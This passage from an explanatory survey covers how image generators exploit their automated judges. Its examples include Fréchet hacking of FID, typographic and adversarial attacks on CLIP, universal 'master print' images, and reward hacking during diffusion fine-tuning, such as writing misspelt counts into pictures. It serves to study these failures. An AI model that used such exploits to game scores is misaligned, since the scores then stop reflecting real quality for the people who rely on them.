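The choice of reference images also matters. Yang and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, to produce an image in one step. Its pictures tended towards photorealism when the reference set was three million web photographs, and took on the set's stylised, illustration-like look when it was 60,000 pictures made by GPT-4o. Training with this loss makes the generator's images more like the reference set, which improves them only if people want pictures like those.

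### When improvement turns into exploitation

A very bad generator can improve a lot by training against even a limited judge. JiT-L is a diffusion model that normally takes 50 steps to make an image. When Yang and colleagues made it use only one, the images were unrecognisable, with an FID of 292 and an FDr6 of 215. Training on Inception features alone lowered these scores to 0.77 and 12.86 and produced sensible pictures.

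The original 50-step model had an FID of 2.59 and an FDr6 of 10.73, so the one-step version is far better by FID and somewhat worse by FDr6. The two metrics diverge more for the smaller JiT-B, whose FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76 while its FDr6 rose from 15.65 to 22.48. Both one-step models would pass the usual test for faster samplers, which uses only FID. The rise in FDr6 combines the effect of training on Inception with the quality lost by skipping 49 steps, so it doesn't measure exploitation alone.

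When generated images are far from the real data, the same flaws plausibly raise the distance in most feature spaces. Once the generator nearly matches photographs in Inception's features, that overlap may shrink, and lowering the Inception distance further may do little for the images or even harm them. This explanation fits the JiT-B run in which Gao and colleagues saw the Inception distance improve while the CLIP distance got worse, because the two diverged after 50,000 steps of training.

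Exploitation doesn't begin at a fixed FID, because it also depends on the size of the steps and the quality of the estimates. With the queue of 500,000 images, pMF-B's FID improved from 3.31 to 1.22, but its FDr6 rose from 13.70 to 17.67. In early experiments that also optimised the Inception Score (IS), Yang and colleagues repeatedly got generators that produced poor images despite an FID between 0.9 and 2.1 and an IS between 500 and 900. An FID of about 0.9 therefore wasn't enough to tell whether a run had improved the images or ruined them.

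Gao and colleagues also showed that a change that only damages images can lower FID. They froze pMF-B and trained a single noise pattern, added to all its images, only to lower FID. The pattern left visible fine-grained artefacts, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. That is lower than the 2.72 scored by clean images from pMF-L, a generator with more than three times as many weights.

This noise exploit is less extreme than optimising noise images to have a near-perfect FID, but it is closer to what a generator might do, because a generator could easily learn to add the same pattern to every image. A fixed pattern can't repair individual pictures, so it presumably works by moving the features of the whole set closer to the real average.

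### A judge that trains alongside the generator

Gao and colleagues call this kind of failure Fréchet hacking and attribute it to the fixed feature space. If Inception's features miss an error, they will still miss it after another 50,000 training steps, and the error can grow. Adding more fixed networks catches more errors, but any that they all miss can still grow. Their method, AdvFD, keeps the three fixed networks from FD-loss and adds a fourth judge that continues to learn.

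The fourth judge starts as a copy of Inception, and training alternates between two updates. The first adjusts the generator's weights to reduce the Fréchet distance under all four networks. The second holds the generator fixed and adjusts the fourth network's weights to increase the distance between real and generated images, which makes that network's features more sensitive to the remaining differences. This resembles a GAN, but the judge outputs a list of features instead of a probability.

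Left alone, the judge could cheat by making its features larger. In the earlier one-feature example, with mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in real images and mean 6 and standard deviation 1 in generated ones, the distance was 2. Multiplying the feature by 10 raises the distance to 200 without revealing anything new about the images. AdvFD prevents this by whitening, which rescales all features so that the real ones have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlations:

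ψ̄(x) = ( ψ(x) − μ ) Σ^(−½)

Here ψ(x) is the judge's feature list for image x, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features for real images. After whitening, the generated images in the example have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the distance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 both before and after multiplying by 10. In practice, the program adds a small constant to Σ and estimates the statistics with a moving average, so whitening only approximately blocks the trick.

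Whitening was still essential. Without it, JiT-B's FID rose to 10.69 and its images degraded badly as training exploited the judge's own objective by increasing the judge's features by several orders of magnitude.

With whitening, AdvFD improved on FD-loss in every comparison. FDr3 in the table is the average ratio for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which neither method used in training.

| Generator | FID, FD-loss | FID, AdvFD | FDr3, FD-loss | FDr3, AdvFD |
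|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | 0.77 | 0.73 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H | 0.75 | 0.72 | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF-L | 0.78 | 0.77 | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| pMF-H | 0.77 | 0.74 | 2.69 | 2.50 |

For the JiT generators, the held-out ratio fell by between 29% and 41%, far more than FID did. The gains for the larger pMF generators were small. The FD-loss runs in the table already used three networks, so they don't show how much AdvFD would help a generator trained on Inception alone, the setting in which Gao and colleagues measured the hacking.

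They also tested whether the fourth judge has to learn or whether adding another network is enough. When they froze the fourth judge, JiT-B's FID was 1.62 and its FDr3 was 8.71, both worse than with plain FD-loss. Running FD-loss for longer, to match AdvFD's computing time, gave 1.71 and 8.63. Both failures look more like unstable training than hacking, because the generators got worse at their own training target. The reported averages imply that the mean ratio for the three networks used in training rose from about 2.6 to 13.3 with the frozen judge and to 6.8 with longer training, while the held-out ratios hardly moved. These controls support AdvFD as a better training method, but they are weak evidence that it works by preventing exploitation.

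Adding a standard discriminator that looks at small patches of the image lowered JiT-B's FID from 1.00 to 0.90 but raised FDr3 from 8.45 to 8.90. This is some evidence against the idea that any discriminator will catch the artefacts that FID misses. The fourth judge's starting weights also mattered. FDr3 was 7.63 when it started from random weights and 6.03 when it started from Inception's trained weights. Starting from SigLIP or MAE gave about 7.4, although memory limits let the researchers adapt only a small part of those two networks.

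Gao and colleagues judged the results by sample images and other networks' features. Their samples have cleaner textures and fewer artefacts than those from FD-loss, but they ran no human study, so it is unknown how often people would prefer them.

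## CLIP-guided image making, 2021 to 2023

In 2021, artists and programmers began using CLIP to make pictures from written prompts, optimising each picture separately and posting the results online. They could do this because CLIP scores a single image against any text. FID compares whole sets of images, so it can't be used to request a particular picture.

Posts by people who made CLIP-guided images are best read as case reports. They show what exploits look like in everyday use, with many generators and with prompts that no researcher chose, but not how often exploits happen, because people mostly posted the pictures they liked.

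### How CLIP steers a generator

CLIP is trained only to score true image-text pairs above false ones, so a similarity score means little on its own. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) note in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* that even well-matched pairs usually score about 0.3 out of a possible 1.

To make a picture, a program keeps the text T fixed and changes the input code z of a generator g:

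maximise over z: s( T, g(z) )

Here s is CLIP's similarity score. At each step the generator makes an image, CLIP scores it, and the gradient flows back through CLIP and the generator to z. The program then adjusts z slightly and repeats the process a few hundred times. Nguyen and colleagues had used much the same procedure in 2016 to visualise neurons, but with CLIP the target can be a sentence.

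Because only z changes, an exploit that spoils one picture has no effect on the next.

### Big Sleep, VQGAN+CLIP and guided diffusion

OpenAI released CLIP on January 5, 2021. According to Charlie Snell's 2021 blog post *Alien Dreams*, people began steering generators with it within a day. Ryan Murdock and Mario Klingemann were among the first. About two weeks later, Murdock released the code for Big Sleep, which used a BigGAN trained on ImageNet. He named Big Sleep partly after DeepDream.

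Around early April, Murdock and Katherine Crowson both tried replacing BigGAN with VQGAN, which builds an image from a grid of entries in a learned codebook. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) write in *VQGAN-CLIP* that Murdock developed a very similar technique at the same time but did not release it. Crowson's version became public in April, and commercial websites had run it more than 10 million times by the time the paper came out.

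Crowson also combined CLIP with a diffusion model. At each step, the model removed some noise and the program pushed the image slightly along CLIP's gradient. In *CLIP-CLOP*, Mirowski, Banarse and colleagues (2022) used CLIP to move and recolour cut-out photographs in a collage. They also mention newer text-to-image models that made better pictures without the slow loop through CLIP.

### Why optimising pixels failed

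The simplest approach is to adjust the pixels directly, without a generator. This raises CLIP's score easily, but the changes usually mean nothing to people. In *FuseDream* (2021), Liu, Gong and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to a photograph. The new image looked almost identical to the original, but its CLIP similarity to the chosen text was much higher. Freiberger's team started from random pixels instead and got an unrecognisable image that CLIP scored far above real pictures.

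CLIP learned from images on the internet, and its training didn't directly limit the scores it could give to images unlike those. Tiny changes to all the pixel values can also add up to a large change in the score, as they did when a classifier labeled an altered photo of a panda as a gibbon. The most direct way to raise an image's score is therefore usually to change it in ways people can't see.

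Even when the search is limited to images a generator can produce, the CLIP score can rise without the picture coming to match the prompt. In a second case study, Liu and colleagues started from a BigGAN picture of a dog and optimised its code for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colours.

They fixed this by scoring many altered copies of the image:

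s_AugCLIP( T, I ) = average over random alterations I′ of image I of s_CLIP( T, I′ )

The alterations, or augmentations, change the colours, shift or resize the image, or cut out a piece. Suppose an adversarial picture of a dog scores 0.45 for "cat". Of ten altered copies, nine score 0.15 and one still scores 0.45. A picture of a cat scores 0.30, and so do all its altered copies. CLIP alone scores the dog higher, but AugCLIP averages the scores of the altered copies, which gives 0.18 for the dog and 0.30 for the cat.

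With AugCLIP, the same starting picture quickly turned into a white cat. The ordinary CLIP score rose about as much as it had when the program optimised it directly. A real cat could therefore score about as well as the altered dog, and the first search failed because it reached the altered dog sooner. Changing the search path is sometimes enough to prevent exploitation, even without a better judge.

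Crowson and colleagues also made many altered copies of each image, using random crops, flips, noise, and changes of perspective and colour. They wrote that the gradient from a single image is noisy and that averaging over the copies reduces its variance. Liu and colleagues argued instead that the copies make CLIP much harder to fool, because an adversarial change must work on most of them at once.

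The dog example favours the second explanation, because the gradient from a single image easily raised the score. But the two explanations overlap. CLIP's gradient is deterministic for a fixed image and text, so "noisy" presumably means that it varies sharply between nearly identical images, and this variation also makes adversarial changes possible.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a judge could match each picture to its caption, given 99 random captions as alternatives. As judges they used CLIP and an older retrieval model. CLIP-guided methods had not optimised against the older model, but DM-GAN is one of several generators trained to do well on it.

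| Images | Correct according to CLIP | Correct according to the older model |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| DM-GAN | 65.5% | 91.9% |
| Big Sleep | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream | 98.5% | 66.1% |

Each generator's images score higher than real photographs on the judge it was optimised for and lower on the other. The older model may be unreliable on Big Sleep's painterly style, so exploitation probably doesn't explain the whole drop to 28.8%. FuseDream does much better, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation, because FuseDream also starts its search from the best of 10,000 random codes and combines several of them.

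Crowson and colleagues used people as the held-out judge, asking them to rate from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched 12 prompts. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, compared with 2.7 for minDALL-E and 3.3 for a CLIP-guided version of the diffusion model GLIDE. The team chose the prompts from its own experience with such models, which may have favoured VQGAN-CLIP, although it used the best of five tries from each competitor. The ratings are good evidence that optimising against CLIP can produce pictures that match their prompts.

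### Repeated motifs, neon and tiny figures

Even with augmentation, VQGAN's pictures often had patches of unwanted texture. Crowson and colleagues added a penalty on large values in the code:

loss = CLIP loss + α × average of zᵢ²

The weight α gets smaller as the picture develops. The penalty made the pictures more coherent, much as regularisation had done in feature visualisation.

Clutter and duplicated motifs were also common problems. CLIP reduces the whole picture to one list of numbers, and a second copy of a motif may raise the score, as repeated stitching did for the fooling "baseball". Random crops could make this worse. The program compares each crop with the whole prompt, so a picture scores well if every part contains the subject. Crowson and colleagues found that another augmentation, which shifts, rotates and stretches the image, reduced the duplicates.

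Janelle Shane's blog AI Weirdness is an unusually useful record because it includes failures. When she gave Big Sleep the prompt "Spiderman delivering pizza", the image first resembled a colourful emu, then became chaotic, then formed a crude figure with a slice of pizza, and finally turned permanently white. She writes that such collapses happened all the time, when the search drifted to extreme values. They usually came with strobing colours, stripes or large blank areas.

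Shane doesn't give CLIP's scores during these collapses into noise, so it's unclear whether they were exploits. A rising score would mean the search was exploiting CLIP, while a falling score would mean the search had become unstable.

Another failure, in which the subject appears tiny and far away, looks more like an exploit. Three attempts at a photograph of Bernie Sanders produced neon blobs. A later one produced a tiny figure on a chair, far away in a white landscape. The prompt "A golden retriever in the Great British Bakeoff" produced a distant tuft of golden hair. A tiny figure has few details that could look wrong, so it may be an easy way to get a high CLIP score when BigGAN can't draw the subject well.

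### Written words in place of objects

CLIP can recognise text in images, so a generator can easily score well by writing the subject's name instead of drawing the subject. Radford and colleagues noticed this ability emerging early in CLIP's development, and found that it kept improving. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, then found neurons that respond to the same concept in different forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider".

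Radford suggested using this as an attack, and Chelsea Voss, a teammate, tested it. The researchers first stuck handwritten labels on everyday objects, which often changed how CLIP classified them. They then printed a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the target class became the most likely one, leaving out photographs that already had that label.

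| Target class | Added text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that adding text to photographs could fool a classifier, a simple model built on CLIP's features. Without added text, the classifier was right for 74.2% of the photographs. The best attacks succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 7% of the pixels. In one example, adding the word "pizza" to a photograph of a chihuahua changed the classifier's output from 17.5% "Chihuahua" to 83.7% "pizza".

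These rates are for unusually effective words, which the team found by looking for neurons that react to text or by trying all the short class names. "Meow" and "$$$" show that the text doesn't have to name the class. OpenAI traced the effect of "$$$" to a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs.

Pixel changes can be a stronger attack on CLIP than text. In examples from *Pixels still beat text*, a 2021 blog post, a sticker makes CLIP answer with the word written on it, and a barely visible change to the pixels then overrides the sticker. But anyone can write on a sticker, and a generator can learn to produce lettering or arrive at it by chance. Lettering also still works after the random shifts that defeat many pixel attacks.

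Some CLIP-guided pictures contained text from their prompts. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, show VQGAN+CLIP pictures for "peas" and "police" that include letters of the word as well as the subject. They suggest that CLIP confuses words with objects because signs and labels in real photographs often appear next to the things they name. A sign is good evidence of what a photograph shows, but not when a program has added it to raise the picture's CLIP score.

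To measure this, they generated pictures for 1,000 English words and 1,000 nonsense strings and ran text-recognition software on them. They also made a version of CLIP that partly ignores spelling, by projecting its 512 features onto 256 dimensions chosen for that purpose. The software found text from the prompt about 29 percentage points more often in pictures made with ordinary CLIP than in those made with this version.

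That figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary prompts. Putting text in the image is a reasonable response to a nonsense string, which has no other visual meaning, and nonsense strings did produce more text than real words. The software also counted a detection when the text shared as few as two letters with the prompt.

The modified CLIP also resisted typographic attacks better. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, it identified the object 77.2% of the time, compared with 49.4% for ordinary CLIP. But its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs fell from 56.7% to 50.4%. The projection had weakened the cue, but the model still rewarded images that resembled writing. The pictures it guided still had text-like textures, which looked less like the Latin alphabet and more like Asian scripts.

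Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) describe both CLIP and the newer SigLIP as vulnerable to typographic attacks, so the weakness extends beyond the first CLIP models. Generators trained by reinforcement learning later exploited the same weakness without being directed to.

### One image that matches many captions

A written word usually raises the score for one concept. Freiberger and colleagues looked for a single image that scores highly for many unrelated captions c₁, c₂ and so on, which they call a CLIPMasterPrint. They solved

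maximise over x: the smallest of s( c₁, x ), s( c₂, x ), …

The search maximises the image's smallest similarity to any caption, so that it doesn't neglect any of them. The first captions were the titles and painters of ten famous works, including the Mona Lisa and Guernica. The paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles. An image optimised directly from random pixels scored 0.54 or 0.55 for all ten, so CLIP would rank it above the Mona Lisa for the Mona Lisa's own title.

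They also tried two searches with tighter limits. One started from an ordinary picture and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 15 out of 255. The resulting images still looked like pictures, with some artefacts, and scored between 0.45 and 0.49. The other used an evolutionary algorithm to search the inputs of Stable Diffusion's image decoder, and its images scored between 0.32 and 0.38. Restricting the search to the decoder's outputs lowered the scores but did not prevent the exploit.

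With 25 ImageNet classes as targets, the image optimised from random pixels outscored 99.92% of the real photographs in those classes. It also outscored an average of 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975 classes. The researchers think this is because many of those classes are related to the targets.

Their main explanation is the modality gap. CLIP places images and texts in different regions of its feature space, so even good matches score only about 0.3. A simplified example with three features shows how this could help an attacker. Suppose all captions share a large first feature, and two of them have the feature values (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). A photograph that matches the first caption has the values (0, 1, 0), so it scores 0.6 for that caption and 0 for the other. An image with the values (1, 0, 0) scores 0.8 for both, although it has none of the content that distinguishes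 them.

CLIP's training would penalise an image like that for matching the wrong captions. But such images don't occur among ordinary pictures from the internet, so training does little to rule them out.

To test whether the modality gap was the cause, Freiberger and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text regions closer together. The existing image then outscored only 3.2% of photographs, down from 99.92%, but a new image optimised against the altered CLIP outscored 63.2%. The gap is probably part of the cause, but narrowing it is a weak defence against someone who can optimise a new image. SigLIP and BLIP, two newer models of this kind, were also vulnerable.

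Artists would not have kept such an image, and each optimised for only one prompt at a time. The result matters more when a generator is trained on CLIP's score, because the generator could produce one picture that scores well on many prompts instead of a different picture for each.

### The "unreal engine" trick

People also learned to exploit CLIP to make better pictures. A user called jbustter, on the Discord server of the research group EleutherAI, discovered that adding "rendered in unreal engine" to a prompt made the results look much more realistic. Unreal Engine is software for making 3D video games. Snell suggests that CLIP was trained on many game images with similar captions, so adding the phrase favors pictures with the same look. "Trending on artstation", which refers to a website where artists show their work, became popular for similar reasons.

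CLIP's score measures how well a picture fits its caption, not how good the picture is. A clumsy drawing of a house fits "a house" quite well. Adding "unreal engine" makes a polished look part of the caption, so a clumsy drawing no longer fits. Unlike the exploits above, in which the search raised the score without improving the picture, people changed the caption so that a higher score was more likely to mean a picture they wanted.

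The trick depends on knowing what captions CLIP saw in training, and people took several months to find it. Crowson and colleagues observed that users much preferred rewriting prompts to changing the method. Many also stopped the program early, edited out artefacts by hand and restarted it from the edited picture. This let them correct errors that CLIP's score didn't penalise.

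## Fine-tuning on aesthetic and preference scores

In 2023, researchers began using aesthetic and preference scores to fine-tune the weights of trained text-to-image models. Unlike an exploit found during a CLIP-guided search, an exploit learned in fine-tuning can affect every image the model later generates, including images for prompts that were not used in training.

### The LAION aesthetic predictor

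One of the first rewards of this kind came from LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open image datasets. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes a model that predicts how much people will say they like an image, on a scale from 1 to 10. It takes CLIP's features f(x) for the image and computes only a weighted sum:

score = w · f(x) + b

Training fit the weights w and the constant b to human ratings. Schuhmann, LAION's founder, also tried more complex models, some of which predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. He kept the linear model because the images it ranked highest looked best to him.

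A linear score is a flawed training target because the same features maximize it for every prompt. Suppose each image has only two features, scaled so that their squares sum to 1, and the score is 3f₁ + 4f₂ + 2. An image with features (1, 0) scores 5 and one with (0, 1) scores 6. The highest possible score is 7, at (0.6, 0.8). The prompt doesn't appear in the formula, so a generator trained only on this score will tend to move all its pictures towards that point.

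Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where the ratings came from:

| Source | Images | Median ratings per image | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis | 255,530 | 201 | Members of a photography contest website |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

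The figure of 176,000 ratings sometimes given for the predictor counts only those in EleutherAI's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, a collection of AI-generated images. Its 50 most active raters supplied 87.4% of the scores. The contest photographs have many more votes each, but voters judged how good each photograph was as an entry on a set theme. Entries on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor treats all the ratings as one scale, so it may have learned to mark down gloomy subjects. Thoukydidis and hlky, writing for LAION in *Collaboration between LAION and the Stable Horde*, called the three datasets limited.

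LAION first used the predictor to filter training data. Of 2.37 billion web images with English captions, 600 million scored at least 5, and the first version of Stable Diffusion trained on those. Only 625,000 images, about one in 3,800, scored at least 6.5.

To find out what gets a high score, Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on two art collections. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, 177 reached 6.5, and 132 of those were oil paintings or Japanese woodblock prints. In WikiArt, which is mostly modern Western art, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, reached 6.5, but only one of 762 works by Picasso did. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. In LAION's own data, images were more likely to pass the 6.5 threshold if their captions mentioned women than if they mentioned men. Picasso's low scores show how narrow a range of art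 the predictor rates as "aesthetic", though they aren't an exploit.

### Models of people's choices

The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so a beautiful picture of the wrong thing can score well. Preference models take both the prompt and the image as input, and learn from people's choices between images for the same prompt. A common way to train them is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores r of two images A and B into a probability:

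P( people prefer A to B ) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(r_A − r_B) )

Two images with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring image's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

Three widely used preference models date from 2023. For *ImageReward* (2023), annotators rated images on how well they matched the prompt, on fidelity and on harmlessness, then ranked them. In two months they produced 136,892 compared pairs for 8,878 prompts written by real users. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes the other two, PickScore and HPSv2 (Human Preference Score v2), as fine-tuned versions of the same large CLIP model. PickScore was trained on the choices of web app users, who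 generated pairs of images and chose between them. HPSv2 was trained on the choices of annotators who compared images from many generators and were told to consider the prompt.

In all three cases, people compared images made by the generators of the time. Their choices are weak evidence of how people would judge other kinds of images, which a generator may start to produce once it is trained on the score.

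### Two ways to train on a reward

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated the steps of a diffusion model as a series of decisions. Their method is called DDPO, for denoising diffusion policy optimization. At each of 50 steps, the model computes the centre of a bell curve and draws the next, slightly cleaner image from that curve. The program can therefore calculate how likely each draw was. After the last step, the judge scores the finished image, and the weights θ move in the direction

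average of [ r(x₀, c) × sum over steps t of ∇_θ log p_θ( x_{t−1} | x_t, c ) ]

Here c is the prompt, x₀ is the finished image and x_t is the image with t steps to go. In practice, r is the score minus the average for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation.

Suppose the curve for a single pixel value has its centre at 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the program draws 0.53. The gradient of log p with respect to the centre is (0.53 − 0.50) / 0.1² = 3. The update moves the centre up, towards the drawn value, if the finished image scores above average for its prompt, and down if it scores below average. Since reinforcement learning uses only the score, any program that returns a number can serve as the reward.

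Clark and colleagues used the judge's gradient instead. Their method, DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning), follows the gradient from the final score back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. To save memory, it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, called LoRA weights. Following the gradient back through all 50 steps worked badly, apparently because it grew too large along the way. Following it through only the last step worked better and took less computation. Stable Diffusion 1.4's HPSv2 score rose from 0.270 to 0.303 with all 50 steps, and to 0.347 with only the last.

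ImageReward had proposed a similar method, ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning). It stops denoising at a random late step, predicts the finished image in one jump and sends the gradient back through that prediction. A DRaFT variant, which adds fresh noise to the finished image and averages over several noisy versions, trained about twice as fast as ReFL. On the LAION aesthetic score, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

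### Noise and misspelt numbers

Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO on several rewards, including the size of the image file after JPEG compression. When rewarded for large files, the model first added fine noise and sharp edges to its pictures of animals, and eventually produced only noise.

JPEG compression is a fixed procedure, not a learned judge, and the score was correct because noise is hard to compress. But the score did not measure whether the image showed an animal. The run is still relevant to learned judges because it shows that a generator trained on ordinary pictures can end up producing pure noise if noise keeps getting a higher reward and no constraint prevents this.

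Another reward did use learned judges. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, described each picture, and a language network measured how similar the description was to the prompt. Training on this reward worked well for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original model had never drawn correctly. For prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture, as in an image of eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

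This is cue substitution and relies on the same weakness as the typographic attacks on CLIP, but here nobody directed the generator to add text. DDPO doesn't use the judge's gradient, so the generator must have drawn something like lettering by chance, received a higher score and gradually drawn more of it. Stable Diffusion was bad at spelling, but LLaVA accepted the misspelt word.

The third learned judge was the LAION predictor, and the prompts were 45 common animals. During training, the images gradually changed from photographs to paintings and drawings. Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data are mostly artworks. Their first version of this experiment contained a programming error, but Clark and colleagues report that a corrected run reached an average score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. Only two of the quarter of a million images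 from the Metropolitan Museum of Art scored 7 or more. Stable Diffusion's animal pictures may have been attractive, but it's hard to believe that the average one was better than almost every image from the museum.

The change of style also carried over to animals and household objects that had not appeared in training. This is useful when the new style is an improvement, but an exploit learned on 45 prompts can also spread to other prompts.

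In their only comparison with a held-out judge, Black and colleagues trained a model on ImageReward with four prompts and checked it with the LAION score. For "four wolves in the park", the LAION score began to fall within 25,000 scored images. They describe the overoptimisation as mild, and pictures from after 20,000 scored images still looked good. For the pictures in their main experiments, they picked the last checkpoint before each model visibly deteriorated. They ran no study with viewers, so the point of deterioration depends on their own judgement.

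### Near-identical pictures

DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores much sooner, so Clark and colleagues could observe the effects of further training. The pictures improved at first, but later the model produced almost the same high-scoring image every time. One would expect this loss of variety from a linear score that ignores the prompt, though theoretical work suggests that the problem is more general.

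Clark and colleagues tried two ways to preserve variety. The first was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the aesthetic predictor at each step. Even with 95% switched off, the pictures still lost their variety. This may be because the predictor is a weighted sum. Dropping random terms changes the score at any one step, but on average the same features still raise it. Random crops and shifts had worked better for CLIP-guided pictures because they can change which image scores highest.

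They also tried rewarding differences between images in the same batch, measured with LPIPS. The images became more varied, but their aesthetic scores fell and some looked overly stylised. LPIPS is also a learned judge, and exaggerating each image's style is presumably an easy way to increase the difference it measures.

To measure overoptimisation, they trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore as the held-out judge. They compared stopping early, adding a KL penalty and shrinking the LoRA weights after training as ways to reduce it. Multiplying the LoRA weights by 0.75, for instance, moves the model a quarter of the way back to the original. Shrinking gave the best trade-off between the two scores. It also needs only one training run, while each strength of the KL penalty needs a new one.

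Their results on the HPSv2 benchmark also allow a comparison in the other direction:

| Generator | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.270 |
| SDXL Base 0.9, a newer model | 0.277 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained on PickScore | 0.287 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained on HPSv2 | 0.354 |

Training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score about a fifth as much as training on HPSv2 did. Both judges start from the same CLIP model and learned from similar comparisons, so a real improvement in the pictures should have raised both scores. Training on HPSv2 also raised the HPSv2 score by more than ten times the difference between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. Unless a few hours of fine-tuning improved the pictures far more than a new generation of models did, most of that rise reflects something other than quality, and the published samples support this explanation. Clark and colleagues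 themselves describe the models trained on HPSv2 or PickScore alone as overfit, with less variety and less realism.

Some of the improvement was real. Stable Diffusion drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly less than half the time, while a version fine-tuned on HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic score together almost always did. However, the fine-tuned version sometimes drew elaborate pictures when the prompt called for a simple drawing. When the researchers used plain CLIP similarity as the reward, the score kept rising, but after many steps the pictures got worse.

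In one experiment, researchers trained the generator to fool an ImageNet classifier, for example by making it label a picture of a mouse as a cat. An attack that alters the pixels directly does this with invisible changes. The generator instead gave the mouse a cat's fur and left its shape mostly intact. A small change to the generator's weights has to work for many pictures, so it probably can't produce the precise pixel pattern each one would need, but it can easily add a texture.

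Unlike attacks on single images, fine-tuning runs show which of a judge's errors a generator finds without being told what to look for. They can also reveal failures that an attack on one image can't, such as a loss of variety, which is only visible across many images, and defects the judge doesn't penalise, which spread while the generator is optimised for something else.

### Janus-Pro under four rewards

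In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues compared how different rewards go wrong. They fine-tuned Janus-Pro, a generator that produces images as a sequence of small pieces, much as a language model produces text. They used reinforcement learning with four rewards:

- HPS, the preference model.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector, which checks whether the requested objects are present.
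- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to decide whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

The researchers tracked eight scores over about 3,000 training steps. With the detector or ORM as the reward, the training score rose steadily, while HPS, the LAION aesthetic score and DeQA, a judge of technical quality, all fell. With HPS as the reward, HPS and the aesthetic score rose, but the detector and ORM scores for how well the pictures matched their prompts fell. The scores in this run collapsed shortly after step 1,200.

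PickScore did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards, not even HPS. It was trained on the same sort of human choices as HPS, so this is further evidence that much of the gain on HPS was specific to HPS. Two other held-out scores, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently either.

Changes in the pictures explain most of these patterns. When HPS was the reward, the pictures showed style inflation, in which colours became vivid and then oversaturated and backgrounds became more striking. When the detector or ORM was the reward, scenes became bare, with little besides the requested objects. Objects are easier to detect when nothing else is in the picture, and a background doesn't raise the detector's score. Combining HPS with the detector produced steadier and more moderate gains, but the colours were still too strong.

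All four runs also produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with the head of a bear. The researchers suspected that none of the rewards penalised these errors. To test this, they collected 202 pairs of images in which people had labelled one image as free of such artefacts and the other as containing them. They then counted how often each judge gave the sound image the higher score, with ties counting as half:

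| Judge | Sound image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would typically score within 3.5 percentage points of 50%. HPS did no better than that. The aesthetic score fell further below 50% than chance would easily explain, so it may slightly favour something else that the malformed images have in common.

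The judges fail in different ways, which the accuracy figures don't show. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs and was right in 46 of the other 59. It therefore rarely favours a malformed object over a sound one, but it usually doesn't penalise the malformed one either. HPS always gave different scores and was wrong almost half the time. With either judge, malformed objects can become more common during fine-tuning because they aren't reliably penalised.

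### ArtifactReward

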